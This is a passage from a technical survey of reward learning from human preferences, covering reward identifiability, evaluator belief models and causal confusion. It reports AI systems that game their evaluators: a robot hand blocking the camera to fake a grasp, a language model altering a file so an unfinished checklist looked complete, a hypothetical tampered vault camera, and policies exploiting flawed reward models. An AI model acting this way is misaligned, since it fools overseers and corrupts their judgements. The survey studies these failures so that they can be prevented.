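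The proof works by solving two linear equations for each action. In the example, the learned rewards $x$ and $y$ must satisfy $0.5x+0.5y=2$ to match the old average and $0.9x+0.1y=\mathcal{L}$ to produce the new one. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so these equations always have a solution. Rewards of 124.5 and -120.5, for instance, would make the new average 100.

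The theorem concerns what the data fail to rule out, and a real network may learn something much more sensible. A small change in the environment does little damage unless the learned rewards are extreme. If the change made the first state 51 percent likely, rather than 90 percent, a learned average of -4.4 would require rewards of -318 and 322. If all rewards lie between -10 and 10, moving one percentage point of probability from one state to the other shifts the average by at most 0.2.

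### Which data leave the reward open

Theorem 4.2 applies to any data that redistribution leaves unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that this includes the Q-function and everything computed from it. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. The theorem therefore covers an optimal policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value, and demonstrations by an expert who follows that policy or makes mistakes at a rate that depends on the Q-values. Someone who sees only that an expert takes the gamble over a sure 1 can infer that the gamble is worth at least 1, but not which of its two results the expert was hoping for.

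The theorem does not apply to direct comparisons of observed clips, because each clip shows where the action led. One clip shows the action leading to the first state, and another shows it leading to the second. An evaluator who adds up the rewards in each clip prefers the first, by 4 to 0, but the learned rewards of -6 and 10 predict the opposite choice. Enough noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry kind determine every reward except those for impossible transitions. Those rewards matter in a changed environment, where a transition that could not occur in training may become common. If the action had always led to the first state in training, no clip would show it leading to the second, and the learned reward for that transition would depend on how the network generalises.

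A developer can exclude redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action. This removes the ambiguity, but only by assuming that the immediate result makes no difference to the reward. In the example, such a model would assign the action a reward of 2 in both environments, although its true average reward rises to 3.6 in the changed one. Reward models for chatbots usually have this form, since their input is a prompt and an answer, without what the user does next.

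### What people judge when they compare clips

The theorem applies to fragment comparisons unless evaluators add up the rewards they see. Most work on RLHF assumes they do (the partial-return model) and puts each fragment's summed reward into the Bradley-Terry formula.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge a clip only by the total reward within it. They describe one clip in which a speeding car heads for a brick wall but the clip ends before the crash, and another in which the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second clip shows any damage, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first.

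Their alternative is the regret model, in which people judge how far a fragment $\sigma$ falls short of the best available behaviour:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

$V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and then following that policy. Each term in the regret is the expected return lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one. The probability of preferring one fragment over another still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with each fragment's negative regret in place of its summed reward.

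Knox and colleagues tested both models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2. Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, which means they gave people's actual choices a typical probability of roughly 50, 54 and 57 percent. The regret model predicted the choices better than the partial-return model but left most of the variation unexplained.

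The regret model also learned from fewer comparisons. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models led to near-optimal driving. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

If people judge by regret, theorem 4.2 applies to their comparisons, because regret can be computed from $Q^*$ alone. $V^*(s)$ is the highest $Q^*$ among the actions available in $s$. In the two-state example, taking the action is the right decision whichever state follows, so an evaluator who judges by regret is indifferent between the clip that earns 4 and the clip that earns 0. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret comparisons identify the best policies, even when evaluators never make mistakes,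 but their proof covers only the environment in which people made the comparisons.

The van experiment cannot show whether people really ignore luck in this way, because every move on the grid had a certain result. Under those conditions regret equals the negative of another quantity, the change in expected return:

$$\sum_{\sigma} r+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}}).$$

Regret and the change in expected return differ when results are uncertain. The change in expected return includes credit for a lucky result, so an evaluator who used it would prefer the clip that earns 4, other things being equal. Both rules fit the van data equally well, but redistribution leaves the comparisons unchanged only under regret.

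### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

A learner that assumes partial return will misread people who judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function,

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. In the original environment, using the exact advantage as a reward does no harm. No action scores above 0, so a policy gets the highest total by always taking a best action. Learning is even faster, because the immediate score already shows which action is best.

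The same property becomes a weakness when the environment changes. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its charger. The trip takes 2 steps by lift and 5 by ramp, so the advantage is 0 for the lift and -3 for the ramp. Then the lift starts stopping on another floor, which makes that trip 12 steps long. A robot that replans with the true reward gets -12 by lift and -5 by ramp, so it takes the ramp. The learned scores, which match the old advantages, are still 0 and -3. A robot that replans with them takes the lift if every later step towards the charger scores 0, as it did before.

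The problem comes from attaching the score to the action. Knox and colleagues point out that using the advantage as a reward amounts to potential shaping with $\Phi=V^*$, and shaping still ranks behaviours correctly when the effects of actions change. If the score depended on where the lift stopped, as in the shaping formula, the totals would be -10 by lift and -3 by ramp, which is the right order. $A^*(s,a)$ instead averages over the old environment's successor states, so the action keeps the same score wherever it now leads.

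Errors in the learned advantage can cause problems even when the environment stays the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every step, so the best score in a state may not be exactly 0. If some loop of actions has a positive total, the robot can repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the robot will try to end the task even when it should continue. The 2023 paper compared using the learned advantage as a reward with taking the action that has the highest advantage. The two methods gave different results in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, brought the best scores closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias.

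Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to chatbots. Developers have usually trained assistants to maximise the score of the next answer, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward for a single turn, but makes sense if it is an advantage, which already includes the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation. However, an advantage also depends on assumptions about how users respond, which could become outdated.

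Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to separate the reward from such assumptions. They suppose that people add what they expect to happen next to the rewards they see in a clip $\sigma$:

$$\sum_{\sigma} r+V(s_{\text{end}}).$$

Marklund and Van Roy call this total the bootstrapped return. $V(s_{\text{end}})$ is the reward that the evaluator expects, correctly or not, to follow from the final state. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together but uses only $r$ in the new environment. A learner that assumes regret may also recover the reward, but only if the evaluator understands the environment correctly. Suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, near a treasure. A regret learner with the correct map will assign a high reward to the left edge itself, whereas the bootstrapped model can capture the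 evaluator's mistaken expectation in $V$.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that if $r$ and some $V$ together fit all of a person's comparisons between clips, then $r$ alone correctly ranks the person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. This holds whichever environment produces the lotteries, so it is unusually strong support for reusing a learned reward. The result assumes that people's preferences follow some reward that depends only on the state and the action, which excludes redistribution from the start. It also assumes that the evaluator believes the point where a clip ends has no lasting effect on the future.

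### Changing how people judge

Another approach is to influence people to judge clips the way the preference model assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught volunteers the rewards of a similar delivery game and then tried to steer their judgements towards partial return or regret. In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. In others, people learned to calculate that figure themselves, and some who learned it on the delivery game then judged clips from a game about a spaceship. The mildest intervention only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or one about decision-making.

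The table gives the share of judgements that matched the target model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching on one game, judging another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
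| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, people's judgements matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the earlier van experiment. Teaching people partial return moved their judgements much closer to it, even in a new game, although they did not find the rule convincing. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had learned to calculate partial return in the delivery game rated their agreement with it 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had learned regret.

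Partial return is the more useful target in a changed environment, because comparisons based on it reveal the rewards of individual results. But the groups were small, and better agreement did not always produce a better reward. When people learned to calculate partial return and the learner also assumed they used it, the learned reward often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of clips that reached the goal early, and adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results.

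A fifth experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, so that regret and the change in expected return could disagree. In the control group, 65.9 percent of judgements matched regret and 67.8 percent matched the change in expected return. With only ten people, that difference is too small to show whether people judge the decision or give credit for luck. Changing the question did not significantly increase agreement with either target.

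Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting judgements based on partial return and judgements based on regret. The first kind shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the second shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### Choosing when several rewards still fit

Data from a second environment can resolve ambiguity about the rewards that remains after the first. In the two-state example, suppose a learner knows that the action's average reward is 2 when the two states are equally likely and 3.6 when one has a 90 percent chance. Only a reward of 4 for that state and 0 for the other fits both averages. Skalse and colleagues recommend combining data from different environments for this reason.

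Sometimes no more data are available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most methods then pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and act as if it were the true one. They propose making the choice whose worst possible loss is smallest:

$$x^*\in\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathcal{L}(r,x).$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit the feedback, and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. For planning in a new environment, the loss is the best achievable return there minus the return of the chosen policy.

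Suppose we know only that the action's two rewards average 2 at equal odds and lie between -10 and 10. If the first reward's probability rises to 90 percent, the action's average could be anywhere from -4.4 to 8.4. Compared with an alternative worth 1, taking the action could lose up to 5.4, while taking the alternative could lose up to 7.4. The worst-case rule picks the action because its largest possible loss is smaller. This is the correct choice, since the action's true average is 3.6. A developer who trusted the learned rewards of -6 and 10 would pick the alternative and lose 2.6. But the rule can also choose wrongly. If the alternative were worth 3, the rule would pick it and lose 0.6.

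The rule depends on the limits on the rewards, because without them the possible loss from either choice would be unlimited (theorem 4.2). It also requires the developer to know how actions work in the new environment, or to have a world model that predicts this.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. They tested it on a simulated road with three kinds of object, using six pieces of feedback from an imaginary person called Alice. Under Alice's true reward, the first policy was better by 0.39. Under the rewards that fitted her feedback, the difference ranged from -0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL estimated it at the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward from that set could have given an error of about 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback had not established which policy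 Alice preferred.

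## What the evaluator could not see or wrongly believed

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early experiment with human comparisons in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators wanted the right thing and reported their judgement honestly, but they approved because they mistakenly believed they were watching a grasp.

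A reward model that predicts this approval perfectly will still rank the behaviours wrongly. Suppose an honest attempt to grasp the ball succeeds 60 percent of the time and visibly fails otherwise, while the trick never grasps the ball but looks successful 99 percent of the time. Evaluators who approve every apparent grasp will approve the trick more often, so the reward model will rank it above the honest attempt. More comparisons from the same camera would only reinforce this error.

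OpenAI's researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This kind of fix works when developers already know what the evaluators are missing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites later cases where that is harder to know. In one, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist looked complete. In another, people with too little time or expertise overrated a model's answers and programs.

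### Values that depend on things nobody observes

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that such failures follow from what people value. Most people care whether others, including strangers they will never meet, are actually happy, and not just whether they look happy. They have to infer this from what they see and hear, and often never find out whether they were right. Statisticians use the term "latent variable" for a quantity that someone infers but does not observe.

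Wentworth models a person as an agent with a picture of the world made of many linked variables, most of them latent. The person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X)\mid do(a)\right],$$

where $X$ stands for all the variables in that picture and $u$ is the person's utility function. The utility depends on what the variables really are, but the person can act only on an estimate.

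Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in an obscure country. If none of the pictures shows it, she will rank that world level with an otherwise identical one without the genocide, although she would much prefer the second. If a few pictures show news reports of mass graves and she ranks those worlds low, the system may learn only that she prefers mass killings to go unreported.

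A short calculation shows why feedback alone cannot settle what she cares about. Let $o$ be what an evaluator sees and $z$ the hidden facts. If she cares about the facts, her rating of $o$ is

$$\bar u(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[u(z)\mid o\right].$$

A second evaluator might care only about appearances and value each picture at exactly $\bar u(o)$. The two evaluators would give the same feedback on everything, but the first would want a robot that grasps balls, while the second would be content with one that seems to. The test by Skalse and colleagues detects this kind of failure, in which identical data lead to different decisions. A developer has good reason to assume the feedback comes from the first kind of evaluator, but that reason comes from general knowledge about people, not from the preference data.

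Wentworth adds a harder problem, called the pointers problem. The latent variables belong to the person's model of the world, and that model may be wrong. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, but ghosts don't exist, so that value refers to nothing. An AI system with a more accurate model may have no variable that matches one of the person's, so somebody has to work out what the person's variables correspond to in the world or in the system's model.

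Readers of the post raised several objections, and *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates the related issues they had run together. One objection was that a capable AI system will understand what people mean by "happy" or "grasp", so a description in plain English will find the right variable. Wentworth replied that the variable may exist inside the system without anything in training referring to it. For example, an AI system might be rewarded when a person presses a button, which she promises to do in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The system may have an accurate model of what she wants and still produce a design with side effects that she will notice only after pressing the button. Similarly, a reward model may represent whether the hand is holding the ball and still reward the appearance of holding it, because it learned from labels based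 on appearances.

Another objection was that people do not have one definite set of values to point to. People can be described in many ways, just as $\pi$ has many rational approximations. Wentworth answered that a robot with a hard-coded utility function can also be described in many ways, yet "the utility function I hard-coded" refers to one thing. But nobody wrote a utility function into people, so the comparison doesn't show that "her values" is equally definite.

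Others thought the ghosts were less of a problem than Wentworth suggested, because people often revise their concepts as they learn more. An AI system could start from human concepts and adjust them in ways that people would endorse. This seems right for most of what reward models judge, since people still use concepts like "ball" and "grasp" after several revolutions in physics.

The most practically important objection is about whose beliefs the system should use. If an AI system acts on a belief a person does not trust, she has reason to reject its plans even if it has copied her values perfectly. If she would trust the system's evidence, her own way of weighing evidence already leads to the system's conclusion. On this view, a system must learn how people form beliefs as well as what they value. The robot hand is an easy case because any evaluator would trust a second camera's view over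 her first impression.

### Two models that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, formulates the gap between what a model represents and what its training rewards as a precise problem. It describes a hypothetical SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A predictor receives the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

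Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a theft. The predicted video would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly predict that video without representing the tampering in some form, so the fact missing from the video is somewhere inside the network.

The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can reliably answer such questions only for simple situations, so developers would train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into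 human terms. A human simulator infers from the predicted video what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as the answer.

| Situation | Diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reliable label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief tampers with the camera, then takes the diamond | No | No | Yes | No |

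If the labels are all correct, the two reporters agree on every labelled question, so they have the same training loss. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Testing both reporters on more questions answered by the same people would not distinguish them either.

One proposed remedy is to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people draw conclusions from video, while a direct translator needs only a rule for each human concept, such as where to look in the predictor for the diamond. If the translator is simpler, the penalty will make training favour it.

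Christiano, Cotra and Xu then construct a case in which the penalty has the opposite effect. The complexity of the human simulator depends on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones, and the two can keep getting further apart. Suppose the predictor represents the world as fields, and the question is how many people are in the room. The translator must get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and finally people. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, so the penalty favours the simulator.

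They concede that this example is not very realistic. They reject a method once they can describe one plausible way it could fail, because they want methods that keep working when AI systems become more capable than their evaluators. The counterexample therefore shows that a complexity penalty is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in real networks.

### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

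Lang and Forré instead accept that feedback depends on the evaluator's beliefs, and they try to model those beliefs. If a learner knows that an evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, it can treat her approval as evidence that grasping is good, without concluding anything about holding a hand in front of the ball.

Their theory describes each trajectory $\xi$ by its features, which are the properties that matter to the evaluator. Let $x_i(\xi)$ be the strength with which feature $i$ is really present, and $w_i$ the value that the evaluator places on it. The true return is the sum

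$$G(\xi)=\sum_i x_i(\xi)\,w_i.$$

An ordinary reward function is a special case in which each feature is one possible transition and its strength is the (discounted) number of times that transition occurs.

The evaluator receives an observation $o$, such as a video, and forms a belief $b_i(o)$ about the strength of each feature. Her feedback is

$$F(o)=\sum_i b_i(o)\,w_i.$$

The theory's central assumption is that the values $w_i$ are the same in both formulas, so a mistaken evaluator is wrong about what happened but not about what matters to her. Her beliefs may be wrong because the observation leaves something out, or because she sees everything but cannot assess it, for example when she has to say whether a long mathematical proof is correct.

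Lang and Forré first suppose that the learner knows the real strengths, the believed strengths and the feedback, so that only the values are missing. The learner looks for values that reproduce the feedback and puts them into the formula for the true return. Often more than one set of values will do. Two sets produce the same feedback when the differences between them, $d_i$, satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i(o)\,d_i=0\quad\text{for every observation } o.$$

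The returns they imply for a trajectory then differ by $\sum_i x_i(\xi)\,d_i$. Lang and Forré call the set of all such differences the ambiguity. If the differences are always zero, the belief model is complete and the feedback determines the true return of every trajectory.

### A security hole that the evaluator missed

In this example, an evaluator cares about whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. She assigns a value of 5 to working and -8 to a hole, but the learner does not know these values. She gives feedback on three programs.

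| Program | Real strengths (works, hole) | Believed strengths | Feedback | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 | -3 |
| C | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 3 | 3 |

Program B has a hole she did not notice. The learner gets $w_1=5$ from A and B, and $0.6\,w_1=3$ from C. Neither equation includes the value of a hole, because she never believed she was looking at one. Values of -8, 0 and 8 fit the feedback equally well and give B a return of -3, 5 or 13, so B could be the worst of the three programs or the best.

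Program D works but has a hole so obvious that she sees it. Her belief is (1, 1) and her feedback is -3, so $w_1+w_2=-3$. Since $w_1=5$, the hole must be worth -8. The learner can now correct her rating of B. She gave it 5, but with its real features it is worth $5-8=-3$, less than program C.

An ordinary reward model takes the whole program as input and treats the evaluator's feedback as the true return. From A, B and C it would learn that a hole has no effect on the return, since B has one and scored as well as A. Program D would help only a little if most holes went unnoticed. Suppose ten working programs each have a hole and the evaluator notices only one. Their average feedback is $(9\times5-3)/10=4.2$, so a model fitted to the averages estimates that a hole lowers the return by 0.8. It scores a working program with a hole at 4.2, above program C at 3, although the true returns are -3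 and 3. Ten thousand programs with the same share of missed holes would give the same result.

The example also works with comparisons instead of scores. If the evaluator prefers C to D, that one choice shows that C is better than B, because B actually has the features she believed D had.

The same reasoning leads to a general condition. A belief model is complete if the real features of every trajectory can be built by adding and subtracting believed features:

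$$x(\xi)=\sum_o z_o\,b(o)\quad\Rightarrow\quad G(\xi)=\sum_o z_o\,F(o),$$

where the $z_o$ are ordinary numbers. Take a new program that works at strength 0.6 and has a hole. Its features (0.6, 1) are the beliefs about D, minus those about A, plus those about C. Its return must therefore be $-3-5+3=-5$, and the evaluator never has to look at it.

Evaluators can meet the condition without understanding every behaviour, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind of problem that can occur. Even mistaken beliefs can help. If our evaluator marked down a harmless program because she wrongly thought it had a hole, that would reveal how bad a hole is just as well as program D did. But if no evaluator ever thinks of a certain flaw, no amount of feedback will reveal how bad it is.

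Other knowledge can sometimes replace a missing observation. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child's ratings of four stories determine how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three ratings are enough if we already know that the value she places on scariness is the exact opposite of the one she places on moral lessons.

### When a richer model can stand in for the evaluator's own

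In practice, nobody has a list of the features an evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different belief model could be used instead. Their answer relies on a condition called covering. One model covers another if, for every set of values in the second, some set of values in the first gives the same returns for all trajectories and the same feedback for all observations. They prove that if a model covers the evaluator's true model and is also complete, any values in it that reproduce her feedback yield the true return, so the learner does not need to know which features she uses.

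Suppose the learner's model splits security holes into database flaws, which let an attacker run commands on a database, and passwords left in the code. This model covers the evaluator's, because giving both kinds a value of -8 reproduces everything she could say. In general, one model covers another if a linear rule translates the first model's features into the second's. Here the rule is that the strength of "hole" is the sum of the strengths of the two kinds. The rule has to hold for believed strengths as well as real ones, so the translation would fail if the learner's model wrongly assumed she had noticed the hole in B.

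The extra detail can add ambiguity. Suppose the obvious hole in D is a database flaw and the missed hole in B is a password. D was enough to determine the value of B with the evaluator's two features, but with the learner's three, D determines only the value of database flaws. To determine the value of B, either the evaluator must spot a password somewhere or the learner must assume that both kinds of hole are equally bad. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers.

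They show the trade-off in a small simulated world, a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button. Pressing earns a reward only when the hand is over the button. The evaluator watches from below, so she cannot tell the upper row from the lower one. A learner that allows any reward for pressing could wrongly give a press in one position a reward of 1 and a press in the mirror-image position a reward of -1, because the two would cancel in everything she sees. A learner that assumes mirror images deserve the same reward cannot make this error, and her feedback then determines the true return. Both learners' models cover hers, but only the restricted one is complete.

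A belief model must also be easier to obtain than the answer it is supposed to provide. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" can represent any evaluator. But to specify that feature, a developer would have to know how good each behaviour is, which the reward model was meant to determine.

### From the theory to a working reward model

Lang and Forré sketch how a developer might build a covering model from a large pretrained network, using the network's internal activity as the features. Researchers have found some evidence that this could work, since many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in such activity. Covering requires a linear translation of this kind, as do sparse autoencoders.

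The developer would use two versions of the network. The first reads the observation as the evaluator would understand it, and the developer fits a set of weights that predicts her feedback from that version's internal activity. The second reads the full trajectory, and the developer applies the same weights to its internal activity to get a score. In the terms of Christiano, Cotra and Xu, the first version resembles a human simulator and the second resembles a direct translator.

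The version that has to share the evaluator's blind spots is the hard part. If she is only missing information, the developer can show the network only what she saw. For the robot hand, that would mean fitting the weights on the camera's picture and then scoring behaviour with the hand's true position included. Ordinary RLHF with a partial view differs only in that the reward model is trained on the whole trajectory, while the evaluator sees just part of it.

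When the evaluator lacks skill, the network has to understand less than it could. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A network that imitates a person's answers may not imitate her beliefs internally. In some experiments, researchers could read from a network's activity whether a statement was true even when the network's output was false. Such a network might represent the hole in program B internally while imitating an evaluator who misses it, and the fitted weights would then understate how bad holes are.

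Another difficulty is that comparisons determine the feedback only up to an added constant. This does no harm if the feature strengths add up to the same total for every observation and every trajectory. The activity of a real network doesn't have that property, so the constant may distort the weights and therefore the ranking. Lang and Forré leave the question of how much this matters to experiments.

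The covering proposal is theoretical, and its authors describe it as preliminary. They suggest testing it on simulated evaluators with known features and beliefs, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly. A researcher could then vary how much of each trajectory is hidden and check whether the method beats a reward model that reads the full trajectory. A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment of this kind, but research on related problems has continued. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) addresses evaluators' beliefs, and *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses hidden states.

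### Which beliefs matter

The robot hand and the missed hole support the broad view of what a reward model must capture. In both, the learner has access to the behaviour and accurate records of the evaluator's choices, but still ranks the behaviours wrongly because it lacks information about what she believed about the behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy's model of expected future reward already included the evaluator's belief about what happens after a clip ends. Lang and Forré extend the idea to beliefs about the clip itself.

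The formulas also limit how much of the evaluator a learner has to model. When she compares two behaviours, her mistaken beliefs shift the gap between them by

$$\sum_i\Big[\big(b_i(o_1)-x_i(\xi_1)\big)-\big(b_i(o_2)-x_i(\xi_2)\big)\Big]\,w_i.$$

A mistake about a feature she does not care about drops out because $w_i=0$. A mistake she makes equally about both behaviours, such as overestimating the speed of two programs by the same amount, cancels out. The remaining mistakes are about things she values and favour one behaviour over the other. These are also the mistakes a policy can exploit, as the robot hand did.

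Developers can sometimes correct evaluators' beliefs instead of modelling them. The white lines corrected beliefs about depth, and *RLHS* (2025) corrects beliefs about consequences by letting evaluators judge after they have seen simulated outcomes. Training people in how to judge, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, cannot show them what the camera leaves out. Where evaluators can reliably find out the truth, correcting their beliefs is safer than modelling them, because a wrong belief model adds its own errors.

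If the approach works, the learner needs a model of the evaluator's beliefs only for behaviours she has judged. Once it has the right values, it scores a new behaviour by its real features, regardless of what she would have thought of it. It must still detect those features, including the ones she would have missed.

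## Which features the reward model relies on

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from evaluators who see everything and never make a mistake. Suppose a woman wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison pairs a clip of the arm lifting a large red box with one of it lifting a small blue box, and she always prefers the large box. A model that scores redness will reproduce all her choices and pass a test on new clips of the same two boxes, but it will favour a small red box over a large blue one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate that a comparison records which behaviour the evaluator preferred, but not which property of that behaviour mattered to her.

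### High accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. It used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each simulator has a formula for the true reward, which the researchers used in place of human evaluators.

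They first trained an expert policy on the true reward. To get behaviour of varying quality, they made the expert act at random on anywhere from none to all of its steps. They compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons, all correctly labelled. The reward model's input contained all the information needed to work out the true reward. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps. They measured ranking accuracy on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories.

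| Task | Ranking accuracy on test pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Low success rates could simply mean that reinforcement learning had failed to find the behaviour that the reward model scored highest. To check this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both policies. If reinforcement learning were at fault, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher. Instead, it scored lower on every task:

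| Task | Learned reward of the policy trained on it | Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Reinforcement learning had therefore found behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and the fault lay in the reward model.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But high speed was very slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected the score at ordinary speeds, but the policy reached speeds far beyond any in the data, where even a small weight produced a large score.

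The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. The reward model had learned to score how far the spoon moved towards the back of the head, when it should have scored the spoon's distance from the mouth. The two measures rank spoon positions the same way in front of the face, and most of the training trajectories approached the mouth from there. A spoon five centimetres behind the mouth should score as badly as one five centimetres in front, but the learned model scores it higher than a spoon at the mouth.

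In both cases, the model was accurate on the behaviours in its data but inaccurate on the behaviours that training produced. Tien and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards, using a measure of how much two reward functions differ on a set of states. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the preference data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

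### Irrelevant inputs and missing ones

Some of the reward model's inputs, such as the angles and speeds of the joints in the reaching task, had no effect on the true reward. Removing these distractor features greatly improved the policy, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it did. Ranking accuracy rose only slightly when they were removed, so it was a poor measure of how much they harmed the policy. In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help, because the model was misusing the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

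Hiding a relevant input did even more harm. In the feeding task, when the reward model could observe everything that affected the true reward, the resulting policy succeeded 97 percent of the time. (The main experiment's rate was only 60 percent, so the outcome evidently depends on details of the set-up.) When the reward model could not observe what happened to the food, the success rate fell to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the robot did not need that information to feed someone, even though the reward model needed it to learn what counted as feeding.

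In the scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to check these conditions but did not learn to combine them correctly. More data, a larger network and the removal of distractors did not help. Performance improved drastically once the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

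A fourth robot shows that the problem is not inevitable. The true reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model observes directly. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward still ranked the bad policy trained on it above the good one, but with 52,326 it scored the good policy far higher. The robot still ran poorly, which Tien and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning.

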